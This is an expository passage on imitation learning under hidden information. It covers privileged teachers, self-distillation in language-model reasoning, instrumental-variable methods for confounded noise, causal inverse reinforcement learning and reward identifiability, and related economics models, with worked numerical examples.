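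*Better Than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2025) addresses this with a method called LEAP (Learning from Experts with Access to Privilege). The student was a language model with 8 billion parameters that did household tasks in a text game, such as finding a mug, heating it and putting it in a cabinet. The teacher, GPT-4o, had access to the locations of all the objects but was instructed not to reveal them. It corrected the student's reasoning and actions in situations the student had reached. If a phone was on a desk, for example, it might advise checking desks before drawers because phones are often on desks. On test games outside the training distribution but with the same six types of task, the student's success rate rose from 65.7 to 91.8 per cent. Without the hidden information, GPT-4o also succeeded in 65.7 per cent of games.

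Choudhury and Sodhi also varied how freely the teacher could use that information. Students succeeded 73.1 per cent of the time when the teacher used almost none of it, 91.0 per cent when it used a moderate amount discreetly, and 5.2 per cent when it used the information openly. The open teacher would tell the student to go straight to stove burner 4 because the kettle was there, which taught the student to act on knowledge it would not have. A copy of the student with access to the hidden information, used as the teacher, raised the student's success rate to 91.8 per cent, so the teacher did not have to be a stronger model.

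On-policy self-distillation uses the same idea. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews its use in mathematical reasoning. A model writes an attempt at a problem. A copy of the model, which is also given the solution, then assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one) at each position in the attempt. Training moves the original model's probabilities towards the copy's. One of the founding experiments raised a small model's score on a 2025 competition from 36.7 to 43.9 per cent, though the competition had only 30 questions and the higher score came from the best point in training. Later work found performance losses of up to 17 per cent in models that reason at length.

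Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied how seeing the solution changes a model's writing. A 7-billion-parameter model used words such as "wait" and "maybe" about 183 times per answer without the solution, but only about nine times when it could see the full solution. They then retrained the model either on 800 correct answers written without the solution or on 800 written with it.

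| Score (per cent) | Original model | Trained on unaided answers | Trained on answers written with the solution in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8 | 51.0 | 20.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9 | 40.0 | 12.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 89.1 | 87.7 | 57.0 |
| MATH500 | 92.2 | 90.9 | 65.5 |

All the training answers were correct, but some came from a writer who could see the solution and had no reason to doubt or check anything. The student learned to write with the same confidence even when it did not have the answer. The answers written with the solution in view were also much shorter, at about 2,000 tokens instead of 12,000, so this comparison alone does not separate the effect of removing doubt from the effect of removing intermediate steps.

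Letting the student write its own attempts did not solve the problem. When Kim and colleagues used on-policy self-distillation with a teacher that had the full solution, the model's AIME 2024 score fell by about 40 per cent. Counterfactual teaching works in the bandit because the feedback gradually reveals the expert's information. In a mathematics problem, the student can only find the solution through its own reasoning, which a teacher that already has the answer may treat as unnecessary. Self-distillation does better in some other settings. For example, it quickly raised scores on a set of chemistry questions, which Kim and colleagues attribute to a narrower range of problems, where the student has less need to explore.

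Leaked information may explain only part of the harm. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested teachers that saw the full solution, only the final answer, or an unrelated problem with its solution. One model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, got worse in every condition tested. An unrelated solution cannot teach the student to rely on knowledge it lacks, so something else in the training must have caused some of the harm, at least for that model.

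## Hidden disturbances that corrupt recorded states and actions

The teachers in these experiments knew more than their students, but demonstrators can also lack important information. Suppose a pilot tries to fly a drone in a straight line on a windy day. The wind pushes the drone off the line and alters each movement, so the flight log does not show the movements the pilot intended. Neither the pilot nor an imitator trained on the log can observe the wind. Confounding noise is a hidden disturbance, like this wind, that affects both the recorded states and actions.

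A swerve in a flight log might be caused by wind or by a no-fly zone on a map that only the pilot has. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* uses these examples to distinguish two kinds of hidden confounder. The map is expert-observed, so the imitator should reproduce its influence as far as possible. The wind is expert-unobserved, and the imitator should leave out its influence because it isn't part of the pilot's skill.

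### What the pilot meant to do

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, list similar cases. A company chooses a profit margin, but the recorded price also depends on the cost of raw materials. When software helps a person steer, the log shows the assisted movement instead of the one the person intended. Disturbances that last for several steps might also explain why some clones keep repeating their last action.

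In these cases the imitator should learn the intended policy, E[a | do(s)], which is what the expert would do on average if someone placed the drone in state s. Cloning learns E[a | s], the average action recorded in that state. If the imitator learns to reproduce the wind's effects, its drone will undergo them twice, because the wind will push it too. An expert who answered queries during training, as in DAgger, would reveal the intended actions directly, but the methods below use only fixed records.

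Let s be the drone's distance to the right of the line in metres, and a its recorded sideways movement. The pilot always tries to return straight to the line, so the intended movement is −s. Suppose

- s = z + u
- a = −s + u,

where u is the wind and z is another influence on the position. Both average 0, have variance 1 and are independent of each other.

Regressing a on s gives a slope of

Cov(a, s) ÷ Var(s) = (−2 + 1) ÷ 2 = −0.5.

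The clone therefore corrects only half of each deviation, although it accurately predicts the average recorded movement. When the drone is 2 metres to the right, the wind accounts for 1 metre of that on average. The same wind adds 1 metre to the next movement, so the average recorded movement is −1 metre. More data would only confirm the slope of −0.5.

If the log includes z, the learner can use it as an instrumental variable, or instrument. It qualifies because it affects the state, is independent of the disturbance, and affects the action only through the state. The slope is then

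E[za] ÷ E[zs] = −1 ÷ 1 = −1,

which is the pilot's policy. This works because the wind averages out among records with the same z. When z is 2, for example, the average position is 2 and the average movement is −2.

### Using an earlier state as the instrument

Flight logs rarely have a column for z, but they do contain earlier states. Suppose each gust u(t) affects two movements in a row, and each recorded movement shifts the drone by exactly that amount:

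- a(t) = −s(t) + u(t) + u(t−1)
- s(t+1) = s(t) + a(t) = u(t) + u(t−1).

The current position is therefore s(t) = u(t−1) + u(t−2). The newer gust also affects the current movement, so it acts like u in the first example, and the older gust acts like z. The previous position, s(t−1) = u(t−2) + u(t−3), contains the older gust but not the newer one, so it is a valid instrument. Ordinary regression again gives −0.5, and using the previous position as the instrument gives −1. If the clone flies in the same wind, the variance of its position is 4, compared with 2 for the pilot.

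The previous position stops being valid if the gusts last longer.

| Movements that each gust affects | Ordinary regression | Instrument s(t−1) | Instrument s(t−2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | −0.50 | −1.00 | No estimate |
| Three | −0.33 | −0.50 | −1.00 |

When each gust affects three movements, the previous position shares a gust with the current movement, so the learner has to go back another step. But going back further than necessary also causes problems. With two-movement gusts, the position two steps ago has nothing in common with the current one, so it provides no estimate. (A pilot who corrected more gradually would leave some connection.)

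Even the right instrument becomes weaker as gusts last longer. If each gust affects m movements, the correlation between the current position and the most recent valid instrument is 1/m. *Perturbative methods for non-parametric instrumental variable* (2026) gives the usual rule that an instrument is weak if it explains less than 10 per cent of the variance in the variable it affects. In the drone example, the instrument is weak once gusts affect four movements, because the variance explained is the squared correlation, (1/4)², or about 6 per cent. In that paper's simulations, a neural network's error rose from 0.312 to 0.882 as a measure of instrument strength fell from 0.9 to 0.1.

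For policies that are not straight lines, the learner needs a more general condition:

E[a − π(s) | z] = 0 for every value of z.

This conditional moment restriction requires the policy's errors to average zero for each value of the instrument, as they would if they consisted only of wind. Knowing the average position for each z is no longer enough, because the average of π(s) over several positions usually differs from π at the average position.

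### Two ways to satisfy the restriction

Swamy and colleagues propose two algorithms for disturbances, such as wind, that affect two actions in a row. Both assume that the disturbance is added to the pilot's intended action, which lets them recover the pilot's policy even though the wind violates the graphical conditions for imitation.

DoubIL needs a simulator and has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary clone on the records. Its policy is biased.
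2. From each recorded state, use the clone and fresh random noise to simulate several possible next states.
3. Train a second policy so that its average action over those simulated states matches the action actually recorded at the next step.

The simulated states remove the false correlation because they contain new gusts instead of the gust that affected the recorded action. They must also be averaged. In the linear example, regressing recorded actions on individual simulated states would give −0.5 again, because the new gusts add random error to the input. The researchers averaged over four simulated states in most tests and eight in one.

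ResiduIL needs no simulator. It trains the policy π against a second network, f, which learns to predict the policy's errors from the earlier state. The policy minimises, and f maximises,

E[2(a − π(s)) f(z) − f(z)²].

In the linear example, a policy with slope −0.5 makes an error of 0.5u − 0.5z, and f can predict the −0.5z term. With slope −1, the error is u, which f cannot predict from z, so the restriction holds.

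Swamy and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated lunar lander and two running robots, with four runs per method. The experts were programs, and each action received a new random disturbance plus the one from the previous step. On the lander, both methods came closer than cloning to the experts' intended actions, especially with few demonstrations. On the running robots, they clearly outperformed cloning and nearly matched the expert once they had enough data. The performance guarantee assumes the learner faces the same kind of disturbance as the expert.

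Comparing the cloned and corrected policies can also reveal a disturbance. If the instrument is valid, the cloned action minus the corrected action equals the average disturbance in that state. In the linear example, this is −0.5s − (−s) = 0.5s. A large difference that persists with plenty of data therefore suggests confounding noise and shows where it is strongest.

### Testing how long the disturbance lasts

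In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) found that DoubIL and ResiduIL got much worse when each disturbance affected three actions instead of two. Their framework, C2L (Confounded Causal Imitation Learning), therefore searches for a valid instrument before learning the policy. It takes the previous state as its first candidate, fits a policy that satisfies the restriction for that candidate, and tests whether the policy's errors are independent of the candidate. If they aren't, it tries the state one step earlier. Once a candidate passes, C2L learns the policy with an extended version of DoubIL or ResiduIL.

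Fitting the policy already ensures that the errors average zero for each value of the candidate, so the test has to detect some other dependence. Suppose gusts affect three movements and each is either +1 or −1. Using s(t−1) gives the wrong slope, −0.5, and the errors are

u(t) + 0.5u(t−1) + 0.5u(t−2) − 0.5u(t−3).

If s(t−1) is 3, all the gusts in it were +1, so the last two terms cancel. If it is 1, one of the gusts was −1, and the terms often don't cancel. The errors therefore vary more when s(t−1) is 1, so with enough data the test will reject this candidate.

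If the gusts are instead normally distributed, the errors are independent of s(t−1), even though the slope is still wrong. Zeng and colleagues prove that every candidate passes in a linear system where all the noise is normally distributed. Their method can identify a valid instrument in a linear system if some of the noise has another distribution. Nonlinear systems require a more technical assumption about how the errors and the candidate vary together, which would be hard to check on real records.

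Zeng and colleagues tested C2L on the same three types of simulated task, with 10 to 50 expert trajectories, disturbances lasting three to seven steps and seven noise distributions. With enough trajectories, it picked the right instrument more than 80 per cent of the time in every setting, and about 90 per cent of the time on the running robots. Its policies also outperformed those of DoubIL, ResiduIL and cloning. With few trajectories, C2L may stop too early because its test may fail to reject an invalid candidate. Zeng and colleagues also warn that it may perform worse if the way the disturbance acts changes over time.

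### Noise and expert knowledge together

An airline's pricing records can contain both kinds of hidden confounder. Its experts know about seasonal demand that the records omit, and changing operating costs alter the final price without the experts' knowledge. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska represent this as

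a(t) = π_E(s(t), o(t)) + u(t),

where π_E is the expert's policy, o is what only the expert sees and u is the noise. The imitator cannot see o, so its target is the expert's average intended action given the recorded history, h(t).

They assume that disturbances k steps apart are independent. The history up to k steps ago can then serve as the instrument, and the learner looks for a policy that satisfies

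E[a(t) − π(h(t)) | h(t−k)] = 0.

The older part of the history therefore removes the noise, and the whole history provides clues about o. However, the learner gets those clues from the expert's behaviour, so it still risks self-delusion when it acts.

Their algorithm, DML-IL, first trains a network to generate the next k steps from an earlier history, then trains the policy on generated histories instead of recorded ones to break the link with the recorded noise. DML stands for double machine learning, which limits how much errors in the first step affect the second. This is useful because, as *Double Machine Learning for Conditional Moment Restrictions* (2025) explains, a weak instrument makes the first estimate noisy and biased, which then biases the second.

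The researchers prove that, for a deterministic expert, the imitator's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

T² × (c × ε × ν + 2δ).

- **T** is the number of steps, squared as in the bound for ordinary cloning.
- **ε** measures how far the learned policy is from satisfying the restriction. Better training and more data can reduce it.
- **ν** shows how much larger the policy's true error could be than ε. It grows as the instrument weakens, so it increases with k. For straight-line policies in the drone example, with one earlier position as the instrument, it equals the number of movements that each gust affects.
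- **c** converts a difference in intended actions into a difference in what actually happens once the noise is added. If the noise has a standard normal distribution, c is 0.5.
- **δ** measures what the history fails to reveal about the expert's private information. More data cannot reduce it.

With 100 steps, c = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0, the bound is 10 if ν is 2 and 50 if ν is 10. Raising δ to 0.001 adds 20. If the expert has no private information, δ is 0 and the bound matches the one Swamy and colleagues proved.

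The experiments used 40 expert trajectories of 500 steps each. In simulated ticket pricing, DML-IL came closest to the expert. ResiduIL removed much of the noise but could not infer the season, and cloning, with or without history, did little better than random pricing. When the noise lasted 20 steps, DML-IL lost most of its advantage over ResiduIL because the older history contained little information about the current season. DML-IL also did best on three simulated robots that had to run at a hidden, changing speed. The researchers had rescaled the robots' recorded positions so that the history contained clues about that speed. Real records might not contain such clues.

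The user has to supply k or an upper bound on it. One experiment used several values, with a true k of 10, to test the effect of setting it too low. Rewards in this table are scaled so that an undisturbed expert scores 1 and a random policy scores 0.

| Assumed k | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot (half-cheetah) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Ticket pricing | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

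Slightly underestimating k did little harm to the robot, though its results varied a lot between episodes, while the pricing policy got steadily worse. The researchers say that data generally cannot verify k. This is compatible with the C2L results, because C2L's test identifies a valid instrument only under further assumptions about the noise. The choice of solver also matters. When the researchers replaced their solver with two other published ones, only one did well on ticket pricing and neither learned a good policy for an ant-like robot.

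### Noisy measurements of the true state

Sometimes a sensor measures the hidden variable poorly. Bo and Ghassami show how to use such readings to find the action the expert would take most often if someone set the visible state from outside. In the earlier wet-road example, the reading is wheel slip, and the driver brakes at a medium distance only on wet roads.

The CausIL method uses two recorded variables, the noisy measurement and the previous state, as proxies that carry information about the hidden variable. Suppose the slip reading is high 80 per cent of the time on wet roads and 20 per cent on dry ones. The learner doesn't have these figures, only the following data.

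| Recorded moments | High slip reading | Driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Medium distance now, long distance before | 74% | 90% |
| Medium distance now, short distance before | 50% | 50% |
| All moments at any distance | 38% | ? |

The question mark stands for how often the driver would brake if someone set the distance to medium at random moments. At a medium distance, both percentages depend only on how often the road is wet, so they change in a fixed ratio. From the first row to the second, high readings fall by 24 points and braking falls by 40. When high readings fall another 12 points, to 38 per cent, braking falls another 20, to 30 per cent, which is how often roads are wet. The target action is therefore to drive on. The learner can calculate this without seeing the road or knowing how accurate the sensor is.

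If the hidden variable has more than two values, a matrix calculation replaces the straight line:

P(a | do(s)) = P(a | z, s) × P(w | z, s)⁻¹ × P(w),

where z is the previous state and w the measurement. Both must have at least as many possible values as the hidden variable and be informative enough for the inverse to exist. The measurement error must not depend on the visible state, and the previous state must affect the action only through the current state and the hidden variable. If the previous distance said almost nothing about wetness, the first two rows of the table would nearly coincide, and a small sampling error could change the answer completely. This is the counterpart of a weak instrument.

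For continuous measurements, CausIL learns a function of the measurement and the current state. For each previous state, the function's average must equal the recorded frequency of the action, which is another conditional moment restriction. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) treats instrumental-variable and proxy methods as two cases of the same general problem.

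Bo and Ghassami tested CausIL on hourly intensive-care records from several hospitals. The hidden variable was the patient's previous level of lactate, a blood measurement that indicates severity. Because the records did not include treatments, the researchers used a formula based on vital signs and lactate to assign one of three levels of support. They also simulated the noisy measurement. Only the patients' data were real, and the researchers filled gaps in that data by interpolation.

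They then changed the test data in two ways. First, they reversed the relationship between lactate and its measurement. This sharply increased the errors of a clone that used the measurement, but the performance of CausIL's policy, which does not use the measurement when it acts, stayed stable. Second, they tested only on patients in the top tenth for lactate who had been in intensive care for at least 12 hours, and CausIL again made fewer errors than cloning. The theory does not fully explain this second result, because it guarantees stability only when the overall distribution of the hidden variable stays about the same, and this selection changed it drastically.

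### What each method needs

In all these experiments, programs or formulas chose the expert's actions, and the researchers added the disturbance or measurement error themselves. Someone with a real flight log would have to know or find out how the disturbance acts.

| Method | Hidden influence | What it needs | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoubIL | Noise affecting two actions in a row | Additive noise and a good simulator | Longer-lasting noise |
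| ResiduIL | Noise affecting two actions in a row | Additive noise | Longer-lasting noise |
| C2L | Noise of unknown duration | Additive noise that leaves detectable traces in the errors | Linear systems with normal noise, or effects that change over time |
| DML-IL | Noise and expert-observed confounders | Additive noise and an upper limit on its duration | A limit that is too short, or an uninformative history |
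| CausIL | A variable that the expert knows and a sensor measures badly | Two informative proxies | Measurement error that depends on the visible state |

Additive noise is a reasonable assumption for wind or fuel costs. It is less plausible in medicine, where a second illness may change how a patient responds to treatment instead of adding a fixed amount. The DML-IL paper says its method does not suit such cases.

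More data can help with a weak instrument, but not with an invalid one. In a linear system, the error in the estimated slope approaches

Cov(instrument, noise) ÷ Cov(instrument, state)

as the records accumulate. With three-movement gusts and the previous position as the instrument, this is 1 ÷ 2, which is why the estimate was −0.5 instead of −1. If the instrument is valid, the numerator is zero and the error eventually disappears, though this may take a very long time if the denominator is small. A small denominator also magnifies any remaining link with the noise. For instance, a covariance of 0.05 with the noise shifts the slope by only 0.05 if the instrument's covariance with the state is 1, but by 0.5 if it is 0.1. A user who is unsure how long a disturbance lasts therefore cannot simply pick a very early state to be safe.

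## Inferring a demonstrator's goals from confounded behaviour

Correcting for the wind shows what a pilot meant to do in each position but not why, and the reason matters when circumstances change. A policy cloned from a commuter who always takes the same bridge fails when the bridge closes, but a learner that has inferred that the commuter wants a short trip can find another route. Economists associate this point with Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when government policy changes. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore tries to infer the reward behind the behaviour, although many rewards can explain the same behaviour even when no variables are hidden.

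### Many rewards for one policy

If every action earned the same reward, every policy would be optimal, so a constant reward explains any behaviour. Many methods avoid this by assuming a maximum-entropy expert, who also values some randomness. At each step this expert receives the reward r(s, a) plus a bonus of −λ log π(a | s), and counts each later step γ times as much as the one before. The best policy is then

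π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) ÷ λ),

where V(s) is the value of being in state s and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a there. Better actions are more likely, and a small λ makes the expert choose the best one almost every time.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the rewards consistent with such a policy are exactly those of the form

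r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and v can be *any* function of the state. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent ones. The remaining n are the values of v.

For example, a taxi driver who works between a town and a station decides at every step whether to stay or move, each with probability 0.5. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. If v is the same in both places, the first column of rewards below fits. If v is 2 points higher at the station, the second column fits. (Both omit a constant, which never affects the policy.)

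| Decision | Reward if indifferent | Reward if the station is valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in town | 0 | 0 |
| Drive to the station | 0 | −1 |
| Stay at the station | 0 | 1 |
| Drive back to town | 0 | 2 |

The second driver incurs a loss by going to the station and gains from being there, especially when leaving. Both drivers behave identically because the immediate gains and losses exactly offset the difference in future value. Many methods in effect choose a constant v, which Cao and colleagues describe as a tacit assumption that the demonstrator is short-sighted. These methods would classify the second driver as indifferent.

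A second discount factor can separate the two explanations. With γ = 0, the indifferent driver would still leave the station half the time, but the other driver would leave 73 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour for the same reward under two discount factors, or in two environments, determines the reward up to a constant if the two cases differ enough in how actions affect future value. If the second discount factor were 0.49, the other driver would leave the station 50.5 per cent of the time, and it would take tens of thousands of decisions to distinguish this reliably from 50 per cent.

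A deadline can also help identify the reward. If the shift has a known end and nothing afterwards matters, the second driver chooses between the options with equal probability until the final decision, then leaves the station with probability 0.73. This change in behaviour identifies the reward only if the reward stays the same throughout the shift.

All this assumes the learner knows the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) drops that assumption. In a small test problem with two experts, every pair of discount factors on the grid was consistent with some reward, but about 40 per cent of those rewards generalised poorly to new tasks.

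### What a hidden variable adds

In the siren example, the driver's braking does not affect future sirens, so v plays no part in comparing the two actions. The inferred advantage of braking over driving on is simply

λ log(P(brake) ÷ P(drive on)).

Suppose the driver now makes the wrong choice one time in a hundred. A learner with a microphone infers that braking has an advantage of λ log(0.99 ÷ 0.01) = 4.6λ when the siren sounds and −4.6λ when it doesn't. A learner with only the camera sees the driver brake half the time in states that look the same, and infers an advantage of λ log(0.5 ÷ 0.5) = 0, so two strong and opposite preferences look like indifference. Watching another driver with a different discount factor would not help, because that driver would also brake half the time.

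If sirens sounded in only one moment in ten, the driver would brake 10.8 per cent of the time, and the inferred advantage of braking would be −2.1λ, which implies that the driver mildly dislikes braking. A car that maximised this reward would never brake, so it would be right 90 per cent of the time but would not give way to any ambulance.

A hidden variable can also mislead the learner about what actions do, and therefore about what the demonstrator wants. Suppose half of a doctor's patients are severely ill, and the doctor can see this but the charts do not record it. A drug raises these patients' survival rate from 30 to 60 per cent. The other patients survive 95 per cent of the time without the drug, and it would harm them slightly. The doctor treats only the severe cases, so the charts show a survival rate of 60 per cent with the drug and 95 per cent without it. A learner that takes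 these figures as the drug's effects will conclude that the doctor gives half the patients the worse option, and will infer that the doctor has some goal other than survival.

Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which the learner also gets a false guarantee. Their method does not try to find the one true reward. It treats imitation as a game in which the imitator chooses a policy π and an opponent chooses the reward R, from a family of plausible ones, that makes the imitator look worst:

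gap = min over π of max over R of (expert's expected reward − imitator's expected reward).

If the gap is zero or negative, the imitator does at least as well as the expert under every reward in the family.

In the example of the unrecorded tail light, suppose the reward is α times a distance score, where α is positive but unknown. In the footage, the distance was always good after either action, so the standard calculation predicts that it will be good under any policy. The computed gap between the expert's reward and that of "always accelerate" is therefore zero, although on the road that policy earns half the expert's reward.

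### Adjusting before inferring the reward

To avoid this error, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the causal diagram to predict what the imitator's policy would do. For a single decision, suppose that the recorded inputs z satisfy the π-backdoor criterion. The expert produces each combination of action x and inputs z with probability P(x, z), while the imitator would produce it with probability P(z) × π(x | z). The gap becomes

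min over π of max over r of Σ r(x, z) × [P(x, z) − P(z) π(x | z)],

where r(x, z) is the expected reward for that combination. The same r applies to both because z closes every backdoor path. The learner does not need recorded rewards, only a family of functions that contains r.

When there are several decisions, the imitator's probability is a product with one factor per step. Each factor is the recorded probability of that step's inputs, given the earlier selected inputs and actions, multiplied by the policy's probability of the next action.

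Inputs must be chosen more strictly than for cloning, because this learner has to predict what would happen under frequencies the expert never used, while a clone only reproduces the expert's frequencies. Ruan and colleagues therefore require a minimal set of inputs, from which nothing can be removed without violating the sequential criterion. In one of their diagrams, a clone can safely use an extra variable for its first action. But hidden influences connect that variable to both the later decision and the reward, so the records do not determine how well other policies using it would do. Leaving it out makes every remaining policy's expected reward computable, given r.

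The approach also works in some cases where no inputs satisfy the criterion. For example, if the action affects the reward only through a recorded variable, the front-door formula can give the imitator's probabilities. More generally, the approach works whenever the effects of the policies under consideration would be identifiable if the rewards had been recorded. The siren example still does not meet this condition.

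Existing algorithms can then solve the game. One version, Causal GAIL, performed poorly on long tasks in Tagor and colleagues' maze experiments. Another, Causal MWAL, handles rewards that are weighted sums of known features.

### Doing better than the expert

Whether the imitator can beat the expert depends on what it knows about the reward. In a simpler driving example from Bareinboim and colleagues, nothing relevant is hidden, and the driver accelerates only 90 per cent of the time because of random errors. The reward is α times a distance score, which is 1 for accelerating and 0 otherwise, so the driver and an imitator that copies it both earn 0.9α on average. An imitator that knows α is positive will always accelerate and earn α.

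If α could also be negative, always accelerating might be the worst policy. An imitator that accelerates with probability p could then fall short by up to |0.9 − p| times the largest possible size of α. Only p = 0.9, the clone's policy, rules out a shortfall, so exact copying is the safe choice when the learner does not know which outcomes are good.

Sometimes an imitator's success comes almost entirely from prior knowledge. Ruan and colleagues describe an expert who acts at random and earns 0.5, while their imitator earns 1. But every reward function in the imitator's family has the same best action in each situation, so the learner could have found that policy without any demonstrations.

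Demonstrations contribute more when the learner knows the goals but not their relative importance. Suppose the reward is w × speed + (1 − w) × comfort, with w anywhere from 0 to 1, and the expert scores 0.6 for speed and 0.5 for comfort. A policy that scores 0.7 and 0.6 beats the expert by 0.1 for every possible w. One that scores 0.9 and 0.4 might be better or worse, depending on w. To guarantee doing at least as well as the expert, the imitator must match or exceed the expert's demonstrated score on each goal.

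Ruan and colleagues tested their method on simulated models, driving data from highD and images of handwritten digits. In a synthetic task with two decisions, their method outperformed the expert by using extra knowledge about the reward's form. Causal cloning matched the expert, while ordinary cloning and inverse reinforcement learning did worse. Their method also performed best in the highway task, where the researchers gave it the information that the expected reward was monotone (it changed in only one direction as its inputs increased). This task used real speeds, but the researchers chose the reward function. In a task with an unlimited number of steps, their method only matched the expert.

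### Planning for the worst case

Even if the diagram does not identify a policy's effects, the data may still limit them. Ruan and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to Markov decision processes, in which the next state and the reward depend on the past only through the current state and action. If hidden variables may affect both the rewards and the next states, no policy can guarantee matching the demonstrator's performance. They offer one method for when hidden variables may affect only the rewards and another for when they may affect only the next states.

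In the first case, hidden variables affect the action and the reward but not the next state. The method, CAIL-R, looks for a policy that does well even if every action earns its lowest possible reward. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, that lowest reward is the action's recorded average reward multiplied by P(x | s). CAIL-R adapts GAIL by giving the imitator less credit for actions that the expert rarely took.

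A small example shows how this can succeed. A courier works in two districts and decides at each step where to be next. Recorded pay averages r in the centre, wherever the courier goes next, and 0 in the suburbs. The courier stays in either district with probability 0.8, so over a long period it spends half its time in each and averages 0.5r. An imitator that always stays in the centre is guaranteed an average of at least 0.8r, because staying earned an average of r in the 80 per cent of moments when the courier chose it. Staying might earn nothing in the other 20 per cent, perhaps because the courier left after learning that no work was coming. The imitator's guarantee exceeds the courier's average because the imitator spends more time in the better district, which would be impossible with only one state.

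In the second case, hidden variables affect the action and the next state but not the reward. CAIL-T limits the transition probabilities in the same way and trains the policy in the worst environment those limits allow. Suppose an action can lead to two states, with values of 0.8 and 0.2. The expert chose the action half the time, and it led to the better state in 90 per cent of those cases. The true probability that the action leads to the better state could be as low as 0.45, so the expected value of the next state could be 0.47 instead of 0.74.

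Both methods guarantee that the imitator matches the expert only if the worst-case gap is zero or negative, which depends on the data. In the experiments, CAIL-R outperformed cloning and GAIL in a driving task with hidden information, such as how slippery the road was. CAIL-T did best in a simulation that used intensive-care records. When Ruan and colleagues drew 1,000 random environments in which both rewards and transitions were confounded, the imitators always fell short of the expert. In one of these environments, planning for the worst case left the imitator 1.9 points behind the expert but ahead of cloning and GAIL.

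### Separating goals from biases

Inferring a reward also requires an assumption about how well the demonstrator pursues it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue that this assumption cannot be learned from behaviour alone. They divide a demonstrator into a reward and a planner, a rule that turns rewards into behaviour. A driver who gives way to ambulances could have a reward for letting them through and a competent planner. The same behaviour fits a reward for blocking ambulances and a planner that always does the opposite of what the reward favours. It also fits any reward combined with a planner that ignores rewards.

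Preferring simpler explanations does little to rule out the absurd combinations of planner and reward. Any combination that explains the behaviour already contains a full description of it, and a few extra lines of code can turn that description into one of the absurd combinations. These are therefore almost as simple as the simplest explanation available. Observing more situations does not help either, because the argument applies even if the learner knows the whole policy. The taxi driver's second discount factor was informative only because the learner already knew how the driver planned.

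Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner cannot find a demonstrator's goals by compressing the behaviour alone, and also needs normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake. They do not claim that such assumptions are unobtainable. People attribute goals and mistakes to each other all the time, and often agree.

One response is to learn the demonstrator's biases from data, using some assumptions to constrain them. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). Learning the demonstrator's planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network represented the planner inexactly, and the resulting errors outweighed the gains from learning. Lawrence Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that a biased demonstrator can reveal more about their goals than a perfectly rational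 one if the learner models the bias correctly. For example, a driver who never makes mistakes shows which action is better, but not how much better it is.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate study how wrong a model of the demonstrator can be before it leads to the wrong reward. They prove that some errors are harmless. A learner that assumes the wrong λ for a maximum-entropy expert only rescales the reward, so it still ranks all policies correctly. Errors about the discount factor or the effects of actions are more serious, and none of the standard models is robust to them. For example, a learner that wrongly assumes γ = 0 will mistake the taxi driver's coin-tossing for indifference. Hidden confounding can cause errors about the effects of actions, as it did with the doctor's drug.

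Their later work found that, in the worst case, even small errors in the model of the demonstrator can produce large errors in the inferred reward. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan also constructed small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but they identified conditions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model. Whether real demonstrators meet those conditions is an empirical question.

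### The same problem in economics

An expert who acts on private information can look irrational, as the driver who hears the siren does to a learner that has only the camera. Economists often attribute apparent randomness to private information instead. Their dynamic discrete choice models describe people who repeatedly choose among a few options while considering the future.

The standard example is John Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who decided when to replace bus engines in Madison, Wisconsin. Rust assumed that Zurcher weighed the cost of a new engine against maintenance costs that rose with mileage. Zurcher also knew things about each bus that were missing from the data. If these unrecorded factors follow a Gumbel distribution and are independent from month to month, the probability of replacing an engine has the same form as the maximum-entropy policy. The apparent randomness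 in Zurcher's choices then comes from a hidden variable that he observed, but its confounding is mild because it affects future mileage only through his decision.

The ambiguity about rewards is also the same. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that researchers cannot identify people's preferences from the data unless they fix the discount factor, the distribution of the private factors and the value of one reference option.

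Persistent private factors cause a further problem, which economists call unobserved heterogeneity. Suppose half the buses run on hilly routes that the records omit. At a certain mileage, Zurcher replaces the engine in 90 per cent of these buses and 10 per cent of the others. The pooled rate is 50 per cent, which again looks like indifference. But each bus keeps its route, so the decisions on two successive engines at that mileage agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, instead of the 0.5 expected from coin tosses. Three decisions per bus are enough to recover both replacement rates and the share of hilly routes, provided there are exactly two types of bus and the decisions are otherwise independent. Hiroyuki Kasahara and Katsumi Shimotsu proved more general results in 2009. These results require enough periods of data, and types that respond differently enough to changes in the recorded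 variables.

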